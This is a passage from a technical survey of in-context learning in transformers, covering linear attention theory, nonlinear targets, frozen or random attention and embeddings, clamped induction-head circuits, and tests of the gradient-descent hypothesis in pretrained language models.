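The scaling still held. Plotted against $\tau$, the error curves for 20, 40 and 80 dimensions roughly coincided within each architecture, and all architectures showed double descent. The team then measured the number of sequences at which a model can no longer fit its training data exactly, to see how it grows with dimension. The theory predicts that it grows as $d^2$.

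| Architecture | Fitted exponent | Effect of doubling $d$ (theory: 4 times) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, separate matrices | 1.87 | 3.7 times |
| Softmax attention only | 1.66 | 3.2 times |
| Two softmax blocks with feed-forward layers | 2.13 | 4.4 times |
| Three such blocks | 2.08 | 4.2 times |

The theory does not predict the errors of these models, and Lu and colleagues did not expect it to, because a deep softmax transformer need not use the same procedure as the linear layer. The peak was close to $\tau = 1$ only for linear attention. The exponent for softmax attention alone is noticeably too low, so "quadratic" describes that case only loosely.

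With two softmax blocks, the gap between new and old tasks closed at somewhat less than one task per dimension, which seems to confirm the transition at $\kappa = 1$. This result is hard to reconcile with the 2,000 tasks per dimension in the earlier experiments, unless the amount of training explains the difference. In 20 dimensions, Lu and colleagues used 4,000 training sequences and a model with a few thousand weights, whereas Raventós and colleagues used 128 million sequences and over a million weights. The smaller transformers probably had neither the capacity nor the training to store individual tasks, which makes them more like the linear layer. The test therefore supports the theory for small models with limited data, but provides little evidence about larger ones.

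### More tasks or more kinds of task

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, divide task diversity into the number of tasks in the pool and the number of kinds of task. Earlier experiments had found that training on several kinds of function at once shortens the plateau before in-context learning appears, which is surprising because more kinds would seem to mean more to learn.

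Kwon and colleagues model a kind of task as a set of directions in which $w$ can lie, and two kinds can share some directions. Suppose each kind covers eight directions and they share four, for 12 in total. If every task has total variance 1, a mixture of the two kinds gives each shared direction a variance of 1/8 and each of the others 1/16. A single broad kind covering the same 12 directions would give each 1/12. The linear layer's loss depends on the tasks only through these variances, so the mixture gives the layer a stronger signal to start from. Kwon and colleagues show that the layer learns the shared directions first and the rest soon afterwards. In their experiments, a GPT-2 model also left its plateau earlier with the mixture.

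Their result on new tasks extends the geometric picture above. The trained layer can handle any $w$ in the span of the training directions, including combinations that were absent from training, but its error grows as $w$ points further out of that span.

### Nonlinear targets as noise

All these tasks are linear. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, replace the label $w^\top x$ with $f(w^\top x)$ for a fixed nonlinear function $f$. In high dimension $z = w^\top x$ is close to a standard Gaussian variable, so they write $f$ as a sum of uncorrelated Hermite polynomials:

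$$f(z) = a_0 + a_1 z + a_2\,\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2} + \dots, \qquad a_1 = \mathbb{E}[z f(z)]$$

The squares of the coefficients add up to the average of $f(z)^2$. Letey and colleagues show that the layer's error is the same as on a linear task with hidden vector $a_1 w$ and noise of variance

$$\rho + \sum_{m \ne 1} a_m^2$$

The layer thus learns the linear part of $f$, and the rest of $f$ acts like label noise. This is because the layer learns about $w$ almost entirely from the sum of $y_n x_n$, whose average is proportional to $a_1 w$, while the other terms only make the sum fluctuate. The layer's prediction is also linear in the query, so it can't fit the nonlinear part of $f$.

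For $f(z) = \sin z$, the linear coefficient is $a_1 = \mathbb{E}[\cos z] = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$. The linear part has variance $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, and the total variance is $(1 - e^{-2})/2 \approx 0.432$. The remaining 0.064, or 15% of the signal, acts as noise. This noise makes the estimate of $w$ less accurate and also remains as an error in the prediction. Longer contexts and more training data can remove the first effect but not the second. In simulations with 64 dimensions, the error on the sine task matched the error on a linear task with correspondingly more noise.

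For $f(z) = z^2$, the linear coefficient is $\mathbb{E}[z^3] = 0$ and the layer learns nothing. Reversing the sign of the query reverses the layer's prediction but leaves the right answer unchanged, so the layer's error is lowest when it always predicts zero. With noiseless labels, that error is 3. A model that always predicted the average label, 1, would have an error of 2, but the layer has no constant term. Without a weight penalty, training on a finite set of sequences makes the layer fit noise, which raises the error to $3/(1-\tau)$ for $\tau < 1$ and $3\tau/(\tau-1)$ for $\tau > 1$, whatever the context length and the number of tasks.

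If $a_1$ is not zero, the transition still occurs at one task per dimension, but above that point the error levels off at the higher noise level. A close match between linear attention and a transformer on linear regression therefore does not predict how they compare on nonlinear functions.

### A feed-forward layer with frozen first weights

Ordinary transformers have a nonlinear feed-forward layer after attention, which could supply the missing terms. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Asymptotic Study of In-Context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models*, add one in a form that keeps the mathematics manageable:

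$$\hat y_q = \sum_{j=1}^{m} b_j\, \phi\big(f_j^\top h\big)$$

Here $h$ is a vector of the entries of the feature matrix $H$, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function, and the vectors $f_j$ are random and frozen. The $f_j$ also replace the attention weights, so attention is frozen too. Only the output weights $b_j$ are trained, again by ridge regression, but now on the $m$ outputs of the hidden units.

Each hidden unit receives a random sum of about $d^2$ entries, which is nearly Gaussian, so $\phi$ also has an expansion in Hermite polynomials. Demir and Doğan show that replacing $\phi$ with a polynomial of finite degree plus independent noise leaves the model's error unchanged. For a linear layer, everything beyond the first degree acts as noise, while this model has a higher cut-off. The second-degree term contains products of two entries of $H$, which can add up to the square of the linear layer's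 prediction, the kind of term required to fit a curved target.

Whether the layer helps depends on $\phi$. On a target that replaces negative values of $z$ with zero (ReLU), ReLU hidden units clearly beat linear attention, while tanh units barely did. Since $\tanh(-s) = -\tanh(s)$, the tanh model's prediction still changes sign with the query, as the linear layer's does. The ReLU target equals $z/2 + |z|/2$. Linear attention can already learn $z/2$, and tanh units can't help with $|z|/2$, which stays the same when the query changes sign.

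The gain from ReLU units may be partly trivial. The part $|z|/2$ has an average square of 0.25, and 0.16 of that comes from its mean, which any model with a constant term could predict. The comparison with linear attention doesn't show how much of the gain comes from predicting this mean and how much from learning the curve. On a tanh target, where only about 7% of the signal is nonlinear, neither kind of unit helped much.

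In experiments with 80 dimensions, the advantage of ReLU units became significant once the context had about as many examples as dimensions. The error peaked when the number of hidden units equalled the number of training sequences, another instance of double descent. A stronger weight penalty smoothed the peak.

In a follow-up, *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, Demir and Doğan (2025) note that the feed-forward layer often fails to beat linear attention when its first weights are frozen. They therefore train the first weights for one gradient step before fitting the output weights. Larger steps lowered the error when the tasks favoured some direction, but not otherwise. Larger steps also helped in a test on English and German product reviews, in which the model predicted a review's star rating from 64 rated reviews in the same language. But the relation between text and rating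 is the same in every such context, so a model could also do well on this test by in-weights learning.

### Nonlinearity before or after attention

In these models the nonlinear step comes after attention. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) compare placing this step before and after attention on the same tasks. Their kernel learner passes every input through a fixed nonlinear map and then applies linear attention. Their feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then applies a trained function to the resulting single number. They train this function on new sequences after training the attention weights.

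The order determines how many examples the context must contain. The kernel learner treats a degree-$k$ term of the target as a separate linear regression with about $d^k/k!$ unknown coefficients, and it has to estimate them all from the context. The feature learner estimates only $w^\top x_q$. Once it has a good estimate, the trained function can produce every power of it at no extra cost. Let $c_k$ be the Hermite coefficients of a target with mean 0 and variance 1. With unlimited training data and noiseless labels, the feature learner's error is

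$$1 - \sum_k c_k^2\, r^k, \qquad r = \frac{c_1^2}{c_1^2 + d/N}$$

where $\sqrt r$ is the correlation between the attention output and the true $w^\top x_q$.

In their experiments Gu and colleagues used a target with $c_1^2 = 0.75$ and $c_2^2 = 0.25$, mostly in 32 dimensions. The kernel learner then has 559 features, of which 527 are quadratic. Their formulas give these errors for long training:

| Examples in the context | Linear attention | Kernel learner | Feature learner |
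|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 32,768 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The kernel learner recovers half of the linear part with 43 examples but needs about 2,100 to recover half of the quadratic part. It also needs more training because its attention matrix has $559^2 \approx 312{,}000$ weights, compared with 1,024 for the feature learner.

Those extra weights can help a learner memorise its training tasks. Gu and colleagues trained both learners on only 24 tasks. With 1.2 million training sequences, the kernel learner had a lower error than the other learner on those tasks (0.037 against 0.046) but a much higher error on new ones (0.66 against 0.35). Both learners had too few tasks to cover their directions, but the shortfall was much larger for the kernel learner, which had 559 features.

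The feature learner has two weaknesses. Its final function is fitted to the context length used in training, so a longer context at test time can increase its error, while the kernel learner always benefits from more examples. The feature learner also depends on the linear part of the target. For $z^2$ the coefficient $c_1$ is zero, so attention finds no direction and the final function has no useful input. By the same formulas, a kernel learner with quadratic features could still learn that target, given on the order of $d^2$ examples. So a nonlinear layer after attention can improve predictions once attention has found the direction, but it can't find the direction itself. These results are for a single layer of linear attention, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether the contrast holds with softmax, more layers or joint training.

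### Correlated inputs and architectural mismatch

The theory also assumes that the examples in a context are independent, which is rarely true of real sequences. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, let nearby inputs resemble each other. If the query is independent of the context, they find that $N$ correlated examples are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\, N$$

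independent ones. The number $k_2$ is the sum of squared correlations between one input and all the inputs in the context, itself included, averaged over positions. It is 1 for independent inputs. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.78 and the correlation decays exponentially with distance, $k_2$ is about 4, so 100 examples with little label noise are worth about 25. Noisier labels reduce the loss, because a near-repeat of an input still brings a new draw of the noise. At $\rho = 1$ the same 100 examples are worth about 39. The formula holds only if correlations die out well within the context.

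Correlation between the query and the context has the opposite effect. If the query resembles some earlier inputs, their labels are good guesses for its own. The error fell in all the architectures that Letey and colleagues trained, but only modestly for linear attention and much more for softmax attention. They call this widening gap in performance an architectural mismatch. It likely arises because softmax can concentrate on the examples nearest the query, as in the classification experiments of Dragutinović and colleagues. Here the advantage appears in plain linear regression, the task that provides most of the support for using linear attention as a stand-in. In text, a token usually depends on the tokens just before it, so agreement between the two kinds of attention on independent examples is weak evidence that they would agree on language.

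## Freezing and clamping parts of ordinary transformers

The theorists in the earlier sections froze weights to make their equations solvable. Experimenters can also freeze one part of an ordinary transformer at its random starting values, train the rest as usual, and see which tasks the model still learns. If the model learns a task, the frozen part doesn't need training for that task, although an ordinary transformer may still use that part. If the model fails to learn a task, a theory that freezes the same part can't explain how ordinary transformers do that task.

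### Random attention with and without access to the input

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared an ordinary transformer of the Llama type, a common design for language models, with three altered versions. Frozen-QK keeps its query and key matrices at their random starting values. Frozen-MLP does the same with its feed-forward layers. MixiT has no queries or keys at all, and gives position $s$ the weight

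$$a_{ts} = \mathbb{1}\{s=t\} + m_{ts} - \bar m_t$$

at position $t$. The $m_{ts}$ are small random numbers drawn once, and subtracting their average $\bar m_t$ makes the weights sum to one. Each position therefore mixes the others in the same proportions for every input.

Two of the tasks need information from the context. Retrieval is the recall task with up to 30 pairs. In the $k$-hop task, the model finds the last occurrence of the current token, takes the token that followed it, and repeats the lookup up to 16 times.

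| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | Frozen-MLP | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97% | 100% | 11% |
| $k$-hop lookup | 99.99% | 97% | 99.9% | 49% |
| Ten-digit addition | 99% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 96% | 97% | – | 96% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 91% | 91% | – | 93% |
| Random facts, small model | 100% | 69% | 19% | 67% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16 | 22 | – | 42 |
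| Perplexity on educational web text | 21 | 24 | – | 59 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Dong and colleagues report its logarithm, which makes Frozen-QK look closer to the ordinary transformer than it is. Frozen-QK's perplexity is about a third higher than the ordinary transformer's on Wikipedia text and 12% higher on web text.

MixiT's retrieval score is no better than guessing. Picking at random among the values in the sequence would give the right answer 13% of the time, averaged over sequences of 1 to 30 pairs. Addition is different because the digits to be added are always at the same positions, so the positions to combine don't depend on the tokens. MixiT still needed many different random mixtures to do well on balanced parentheses, where its accuracy rose from 78% with 4 heads to 92% with 256.

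Dong and colleagues suggest using MixiT to test whether a task requires reasoning from the context. This test could mislead, because in Gibson and colleagues' experiments, a model with fixed attention operations learned to predict new Markov chains from the context. Averaging over all neighbouring pairs is enough for that task. MixiT's failure is evidence about looking up one particular item, which is only one form of in-context learning.

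Dong and colleagues also argue that MixiT can't represent an induction head because its mixing step is linear in the input. But the feed-forward layers are nonlinear, and very wide ones might still perform the lookup, so the failure has been shown only by experiment, for models of this size.

The random-fact task provides no context to use, yet freezing the queries and keys lowered performance by 31 percentage points while reducing the number of trained weights by only 8%. Freezing the feed-forward layers lowered it more, but also halved the number of trained weights. That reduction does not explain all of the loss, because storage per trained weight also fell, from 2.98 bits to 1.13.

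### How frozen queries and keys can still match

Frozen-QK formed an induction head on the retrieval task, with one first-layer head attending to the previous token and a second-layer head attending to the correct value. Training can still change the attention scores when the query and key weights are random and frozen. Ignoring position encodings, the score between positions $s$ and $t$ is $x_s^\top B\, x_t$ with $B = W_K^\top W_Q$, and training still changes $x_s$ and $x_t$ when $B$ is frozen.

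Suppose the first layer copies A to the next position as $\Phi e_A$, where $e_A$ is A's embedding and $\Phi$ comes from trained value and output matrices. The second layer's score for a match is then

$$(\Phi e_A)^\top B\, e_A = e_A^\top \big(\Phi^\top B\big)\, e_A$$

which is large if training brings $\Phi^\top B$ close to the identity. It can't get all the way there. The retrieval model had width 1,024 and four heads, so $B$ has rank 256, and the best $\Phi^\top B$ can do is keep 256 of the 1,024 dimensions. For random embeddings of length one, a match would then score about 0.25 and a mismatch typically about 0.016, which is ample for telling some 130 keys apart.

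Conversely, Bietti and colleagues froze $\Phi$ and trained the second layer's key matrix, which learned the same matching. Where the matching is stored thus depends on which matrices the experimenter trains, and neither experiment establishes how the matching is distributed across an ordinary transformer.

Dong and colleagues add a theorem that one layer with frozen queries and keys can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on earlier inputs. The theorem covers what the layer can represent, but not whether training would find it. The proof is also weak, because it relies on an earlier universality theorem whose construction uses many layers.

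### Training only the embeddings

Frozen-QK leaves most of the network trainable. By contrast, in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every attention and feed-forward layer of a two-layer GPT-2 model and trained only the token embeddings, position embeddings and unembedding. For retrieval, that left about 627,000 trained weights and 25 million frozen ones. The last column below shows the results of training the unembedding alone.

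| Task (test accuracy) | Embeddings trained, width 1,024 | All trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings trained, width 16 | All trained, width 16 | Unembedding only, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 97% | 0.4% |
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 8% | 12% | 18% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 100% | 27% | 68% | 27% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 92% | 87% | 100% | 92% |

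When only the unembedding is trained, the model is a linear fit on random features, which is the same kind of kernel method that lazy training reduces to. It does little better than guessing on retrieval. Training the input embeddings as well changes what the frozen layers compute. With both trained, the attention patterns on the retrieval task looked like those of an induction head.

Zhong and Andreas explain the successes by "subspace selection". A wide random network contains many computations, each confined to a few directions of its hidden vectors, and the trained embeddings map the input into directions where the computation happens to be useful. For their most direct evidence, they trained the embeddings of a random transformer to imitate a smaller random transformer, and the error rose sharply as the smaller model's width grew from 12 to 32. Their measurements of the hidden vectors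 support the explanation less clearly. On modular addition, ten directions explained 64% of the variation after the first layer of the random model, compared with 22% in the fully trained model, but on retrieval they explained 30% in the random model and 84% in the fully trained one.

Random transformers did poorly on tasks that require storing a lot of information. At width 128, the random transformer memorized 5% of a table of random facts, while the fully trained one memorized 81%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 had a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model of width 32, while the best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

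Controlling the input can in principle do even more. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a single softmax attention layer with random weights can approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness condition, if suitable vectors precede the query. They calculate those vectors from the target function by solving linear equations, so this result too is about what the layer can represent.

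### The identity query matrix in a language model

Bietti and colleagues fixed the query matrices to the identity in a model with one head per layer, where the key matrix alone can produce any attention scores that the two matrices could produce together. The change is more restrictive in an ordinary transformer with several narrow heads, because each head then uses its own fixed block of the vector's entries as its query, and earlier layers have to put the right information there.

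Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, show how they could. An attention layer depends on its input $X$ only through $XW_Q$, $XW_K$ and $XW_V$. If $W_Q$ is invertible, the layer therefore gives the same output for the input $XW_Q$ with the three matrices

$$I, \qquad W_Q^{-1}W_K, \qquad W_Q^{-1}W_V$$

The preceding layers have to supply $XW_Q$ instead of $X$. For a model with several layers, the proof that they can do this requires removing normalization and either removing some residual connections or making all layers share weights.

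Karbevski and Mijoski trained GPT-style models from scratch on about 29.5 billion tokens of web text. A model with 117 million parameters, fixed query matrices and rescaled attention scores matched the validation loss of an ordinary model with 124 million parameters. This is good evidence that the simplification does not limit what a small language model can achieve, though they have yet to repeat the runs with several random seeds. It doesn't establish that both models take the same path during training. The models with fixed query matrices benefited from higher learning rates, which Karbevski and Mijoski attribute to the scores depending on one trained matrix instead of a product of two.

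### Attention without query, key or value weights

Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, fixed all three matrices to the identity. Their model, SGPT, also has a frozen random embedding, and it divides each row of scores by the sum of their absolute values instead of applying softmax. If the rows of $H$ are the vectors at each position, attention becomes

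$$\phi(HH^\top)\,H$$

where $\phi$ is that division. A trained projection and a feed-forward layer with one trained matrix follow. They change the vectors that enter the next layer, so only the first layer's attention is entirely independent of training.

Abedsoltan and colleagues compared SGPT with GPT-2 models on five synthetic tasks with 20 input dimensions: linear regression with one noise level, linear regression with two noise levels, sparse linear regression, small random neural networks and decision trees. The best SGPT had eight layers and width 256, and its error curves were close to GPT-2's on all five tasks. The decision-tree comparison is weaker than the others because GPT-2 did poorly with inputs and labels in the same token, so they substituted a model that another team had trained.

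One layer without $\phi$ explains much of this. For a query with an empty label, the last entry of $HH^\top H$ on the raw examples is $\sum_n y_n\, x_n^\top x_q$, the single step of gradient descent that linear attention learns in regression. More generally, attention can average labels by similarity:

$$\hat y_q = \frac{\sum_n K(x_q, x_n)\, y_n}{\sum_n K(x_q, x_n)}$$

With $K(x,x') = 1/\|x-x'\|^d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, this estimate has no adjustable parameter and approaches the best possible prediction as the number of examples in the context grows without limit. SGPT uses dot products instead, which this guarantee does not cover.

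The paper's title refers to a further experiment with plain feed-forward networks. A network that received the whole context as one long vector improved with more training tasks but not with more examples in the context. A network that received only the output of an attention step without weights improved with more examples but not with more tasks. A network that received both inputs improved in both ways. For these tasks, the benefit of a longer context therefore comes from the attention operation itself, not from trained attention weights.

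Regression suits such a model because each token holds an input and its label, and the prediction depends on similarity between inputs. In the recall task, each label has to attend to its own item, but the two are unrelated random vectors. Raw similarity in the first layer therefore doesn't favor a label's own item over the others, so SGPT's success on regression is not evidence that it could form an induction head.

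### Clamping the steps of an induction head

Freezing a part at random values tests whether it needs training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* also describes clamping, which gives a part a perfect value from the start to test whether learning that part is what slows training. Its experiments used two-layer attention-only transformers with softmax, normalization and eight heads per layer, trained to label handwritten characters from two examples in the context.

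The paper divides the induction head into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token's content into the current position.
3. The second layer reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the vectors.
4. It matches the query with the right key.
5. It copies the attended label to the output.

Fixing weights was a poor way to clamp a step. When the researchers gave a new model the trained first layer from an earlier run, the model learned much faster if both runs had the same starting weights. A first layer from a run with different starting weights writes its copies into different directions, which the second layer has to find. The researchers therefore set activations instead. To clamp the first layer on the sequence A 0 B 1 A, for example, they computed the second layer's attention as if each label's position held a copy of its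 character, and applied that attention to the original tokens. This makes the task somewhat easier than a perfect first layer would, because the copies no longer overlap with the original content.

| Clamped throughout training | Still to be learned | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1, in one head | Steps 2 to 5 | Almost unchanged |
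| Steps 1 and 2 | Matching and output copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Output copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and output copying | Matching | Nearly exponential decay |
| First layer and matching | Output copying | Exponential decay, no plateau |

The paper concludes that the first layer, the matching step and the output copying step are three interacting subcircuits. It attributes the sudden drop to the effect of multiplied factors described earlier. Clamping tests this explanation by removing the factors from a transformer one at a time. The three subcircuits correspond to the numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that Muşat and colleagues derived for the recall task. However, no experiment clamped both second-layer subcircuits and left only the first layer to learn, so the evidence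 that the first layer is a single smooth component is indirect.

Clamping also showed why some data delay the drop. More character classes slowed the matching step but not output copying, while more labels slowed output copying but not matching. This difference would not have been visible in measurements on an unclamped run. When the researchers inserted perfect matching into saved checkpoints of normal training, output copying also seemed to improve suddenly. In normal training, the gradient for output copying depends on how well the other parts work, so delays in those parts delay output copying too.

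Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, reached a similar result with one layer of linear attention and a nonlinear feed-forward layer. The model had to output the sums of neighbouring numbers, which is not in-context learning because the rule is fixed. Starting training with the embeddings, query matrix and key matrix at their final trained values removed the plateau, but starting with the trained feed-forward layer or the trained embeddings alone did not. Multiplying the attention scores at the right positions by ten shortened the plateau, and halving them lengthened it. Learning where to attend was therefore the bottleneck even without softmax.

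### Substitutes, spare heads and false failures

A model that succeeds with a part frozen may have learned a substitute for that part. Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and trained matrices inside the network, while Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings and froze the matrices inside. Both models learned to look up items in the context, so neither set of weights needs training for this task if the other is trained. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether fully trained models develop the same mechanisms or entirely different ones.

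Suppressing a mechanism during training can also lead a model to learn a substitute. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a model trained with a penalty on the attention pattern of induction heads. The model still learned to continue repeated random sequences by reading the information from positions one step away.

Removing a part after training instead tests what the finished model relies on, and the result can mislead. In the clamping paper's unclamped model, removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the other heads had learned the same job, even though that head alone achieved 98% accuracy. Each of the eight heads could also learn the task when it was the only one active during training, but it did so later.

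Failures of partly frozen models also need controls, because freezing may not be the cause. At width 16, Zhong and Andreas's random transformer failed at retrieval, but the fully trained one failed too, so the cause was the width. The frozen random values may also be poorly chosen. Dong and colleagues' random transformer scored 100% on ten-digit addition with two layers but only 24% with eight. The vectors at different positions became increasingly alike as they passed through more random layers. MixiT, whose random weights they had scaled to prevent this, still scored 100% with 16 layers.

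MixiT's failure at retrieval holds up better under these checks, since the ordinary transformer and Frozen-QK both succeeded at similar sizes. The failure is evidence against any account of recall in which attention ignores the tokens, but not against the frozen-embedding model of Bietti and colleagues, whose attention scores depend on the tokens and whose key matrices are trained.

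## Tests in pretrained language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained on artificial tasks. Two ideas from this work are that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent and that induction heads are responsible for it. Researchers have also tested both ideas on language models trained on ordinary text, and the results did not fully support either one.

### The gradient-descent claim

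One layer of linear attention trained on linear regression learns to compute one step of gradient descent. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) proposed more broadly that a language model implicitly fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt, as if its weights had been trained further on them.

Their argument starts from a linear layer with weights $W_0$. Gradient descent on inputs $k_i$ adds a sum of outer products $e_i k_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the error signal for example $i$ multiplied by the negative learning rate. The trained layer's output for a new input $q$ is then

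$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q = W_0\, q + \sum_i e_i\,(k_i^\top q)$$

The last sum is linear attention with values $e_i$, keys $k_i$ and query $q$. Dai and colleagues drop softmax from a language model's attention and use the equation from right to left. This lets them rewrite attention to the examples in the prompt as an update to a weight matrix, with the values in place of the error signals.

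This rewriting works for any weights, including random ones. Whatever the values $v_i$ are, adding $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ to $W$ is exactly one gradient step of size 1 on the loss

$$L(W) = -\sum_i v_i^\top W k_i$$

Every linear attention layer can be written as a gradient step on some loss, but that loss need not measure errors on the task in the prompt. It does measure them in the regression construction, where the values are the labels or the remaining errors. A language model computes its values with weights learned in pretraining, so only experiments can show whether those values act as error signals for the task.

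Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification datasets. They included up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt. For comparison, they fine-tuned the key and value matrices on the same examples in the same order, with one step per example.

| Similarity of in-context learning and fine-tuning | 1.3B | 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
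| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompted model also gets right | 86% | 89% | None |
| Changes to attention outputs (cosine) | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.00 for random changes |
| Attention scores within the query text (cosine) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of example tokens by attention (Kendall correlation) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.00 for random scores |

The first row is weak evidence because it has no baseline. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model classified 92.7% of all examples correctly with in-context learning, so it would correctly classify most of the examples that fine-tuning corrected even if the two methods had nothing in common. In-context learning also improved accuracy far more, from 70.5% to 92.7%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 73.9%.

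As a further test, the team added a moving average of past values to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which was already known to help language models, so the improvement doesn't favour the gradient-descent explanation.

### Corrected measures and an untrained baseline

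Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and datasets. They found that the original measure of attention outputs rescaled every vector to the same length before subtracting the output without examples, which leaves part of the original vector in both changes and makes them look alike. Two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, would score 0.25, more than either model's average in the table. Without the rescaling, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10. The measure of attention scores had a similar fault because it compared the scores themselves instead of how they changed.

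Deutch and colleagues also added the baseline that the algebra calls for, a model with random weights. Averaged over the five datasets they report for this comparison, the corrected similarities are:

| Model | Changes to attention outputs | Changes to attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalization trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

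An untrained model can't learn in context, so the similarity in attention outputs can't be a sign of that ability. The result for attention scores is less clear, because the trained model is ahead of the untrained one on average, but most of that lead comes from a single dataset.

Fine-tuning also uses information that isn't available in a forward pass. The gradient for a layer's weights depends on all the later layers, whereas examples in a prompt can affect a layer only through the earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a variant in which each layer learns to predict the next token separately, with no gradient from later layers. Across all six datasets, similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores. These values are still low, and the variant's larger weight updates may explain the increase.

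### Comparing the predictions

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared predictions instead of internal vectors. They gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from four classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens the prompted and fine-tuned models shared. Their baseline was the overlap between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting and fine-tuning consistently produced less overlap than this baseline, whether they fine-tuned the whole model or only one layer's value matrix. On one dataset they also compared models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found a similar gap in all of them.

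Shen and colleagues also argue that in-context learning differs from gradient descent because its predictions depend on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order with one step per example, as Dai and colleagues used. Shen and colleagues did test variants of gradient descent that process examples in small batches, and in-context learning was still more sensitive to order. However, they trained for up to 200 passes over the data, and fine-tuning became less sensitive to order as training went on, so a single pass would have been a fairer comparison.

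They also object that more than 99.99% of the entries in the regression construction's key and query matrices would be zero at LLaMA's width, whereas the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weak, because rotating all of a model's internal vectors can fill such matrices with nonzero entries without changing what the model computes.

Shen and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent on a given task from the hypothesis that pretraining on text produces such weights for any task. The regression theory proves the first but doesn't address the second. Deutch and colleagues add that "gradient descent" has two meanings in this literature. In the regression theory it updates a small model, such as an estimate of the hidden vector $w$, and in the claim about language models it updates the transformer's own weights.

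The evidence against the second meaning is fairly strong, but a language model could still run gradient descent on some small internal model, which is the first meaning. Shen and colleagues looked for such a model by fine-tuning single value matrices, where it would be in the regression construction, but they could not search every possible subset of the weights.

A more recent experiment on language models doesn't settle the question either. Xie and colleagues showed that linear attention needs a starting guess when tasks don't average to zero. They also gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B ten sentence pairs with similarity scores and asked for the score of another pair. Adding a smaller model's guesses to the prompt reduced the error, but those guesses carry information about the answer, so they should help almost any method of prediction.

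### Induction heads beyond small models

The evidence in language models is better for induction heads, partly because researchers can find these heads and switch them off. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads appeared abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the gap between the loss on the 50th token of a text and the lower loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The gap then stayed about the same for the rest of training, and it was similar across model sizes. It never jumped in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads.

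The timing alone could have another cause. For example, models might learn at that point how to combine layers in general, which would help many mechanisms at once. To test the link more directly, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a trained number and $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A single layer can then do what an induction head does. As predicted, one-layer models now showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. This is good evidence that matching against the previous token is enough to produce the jump. The evidence is weaker for large models, which may also use other mechanisms, and the team did not remove heads from its largest models.

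In a passage from *Harry Potter*, models predicted the end of the repeated name "Dursley" much better after the jump. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Function-vector heads

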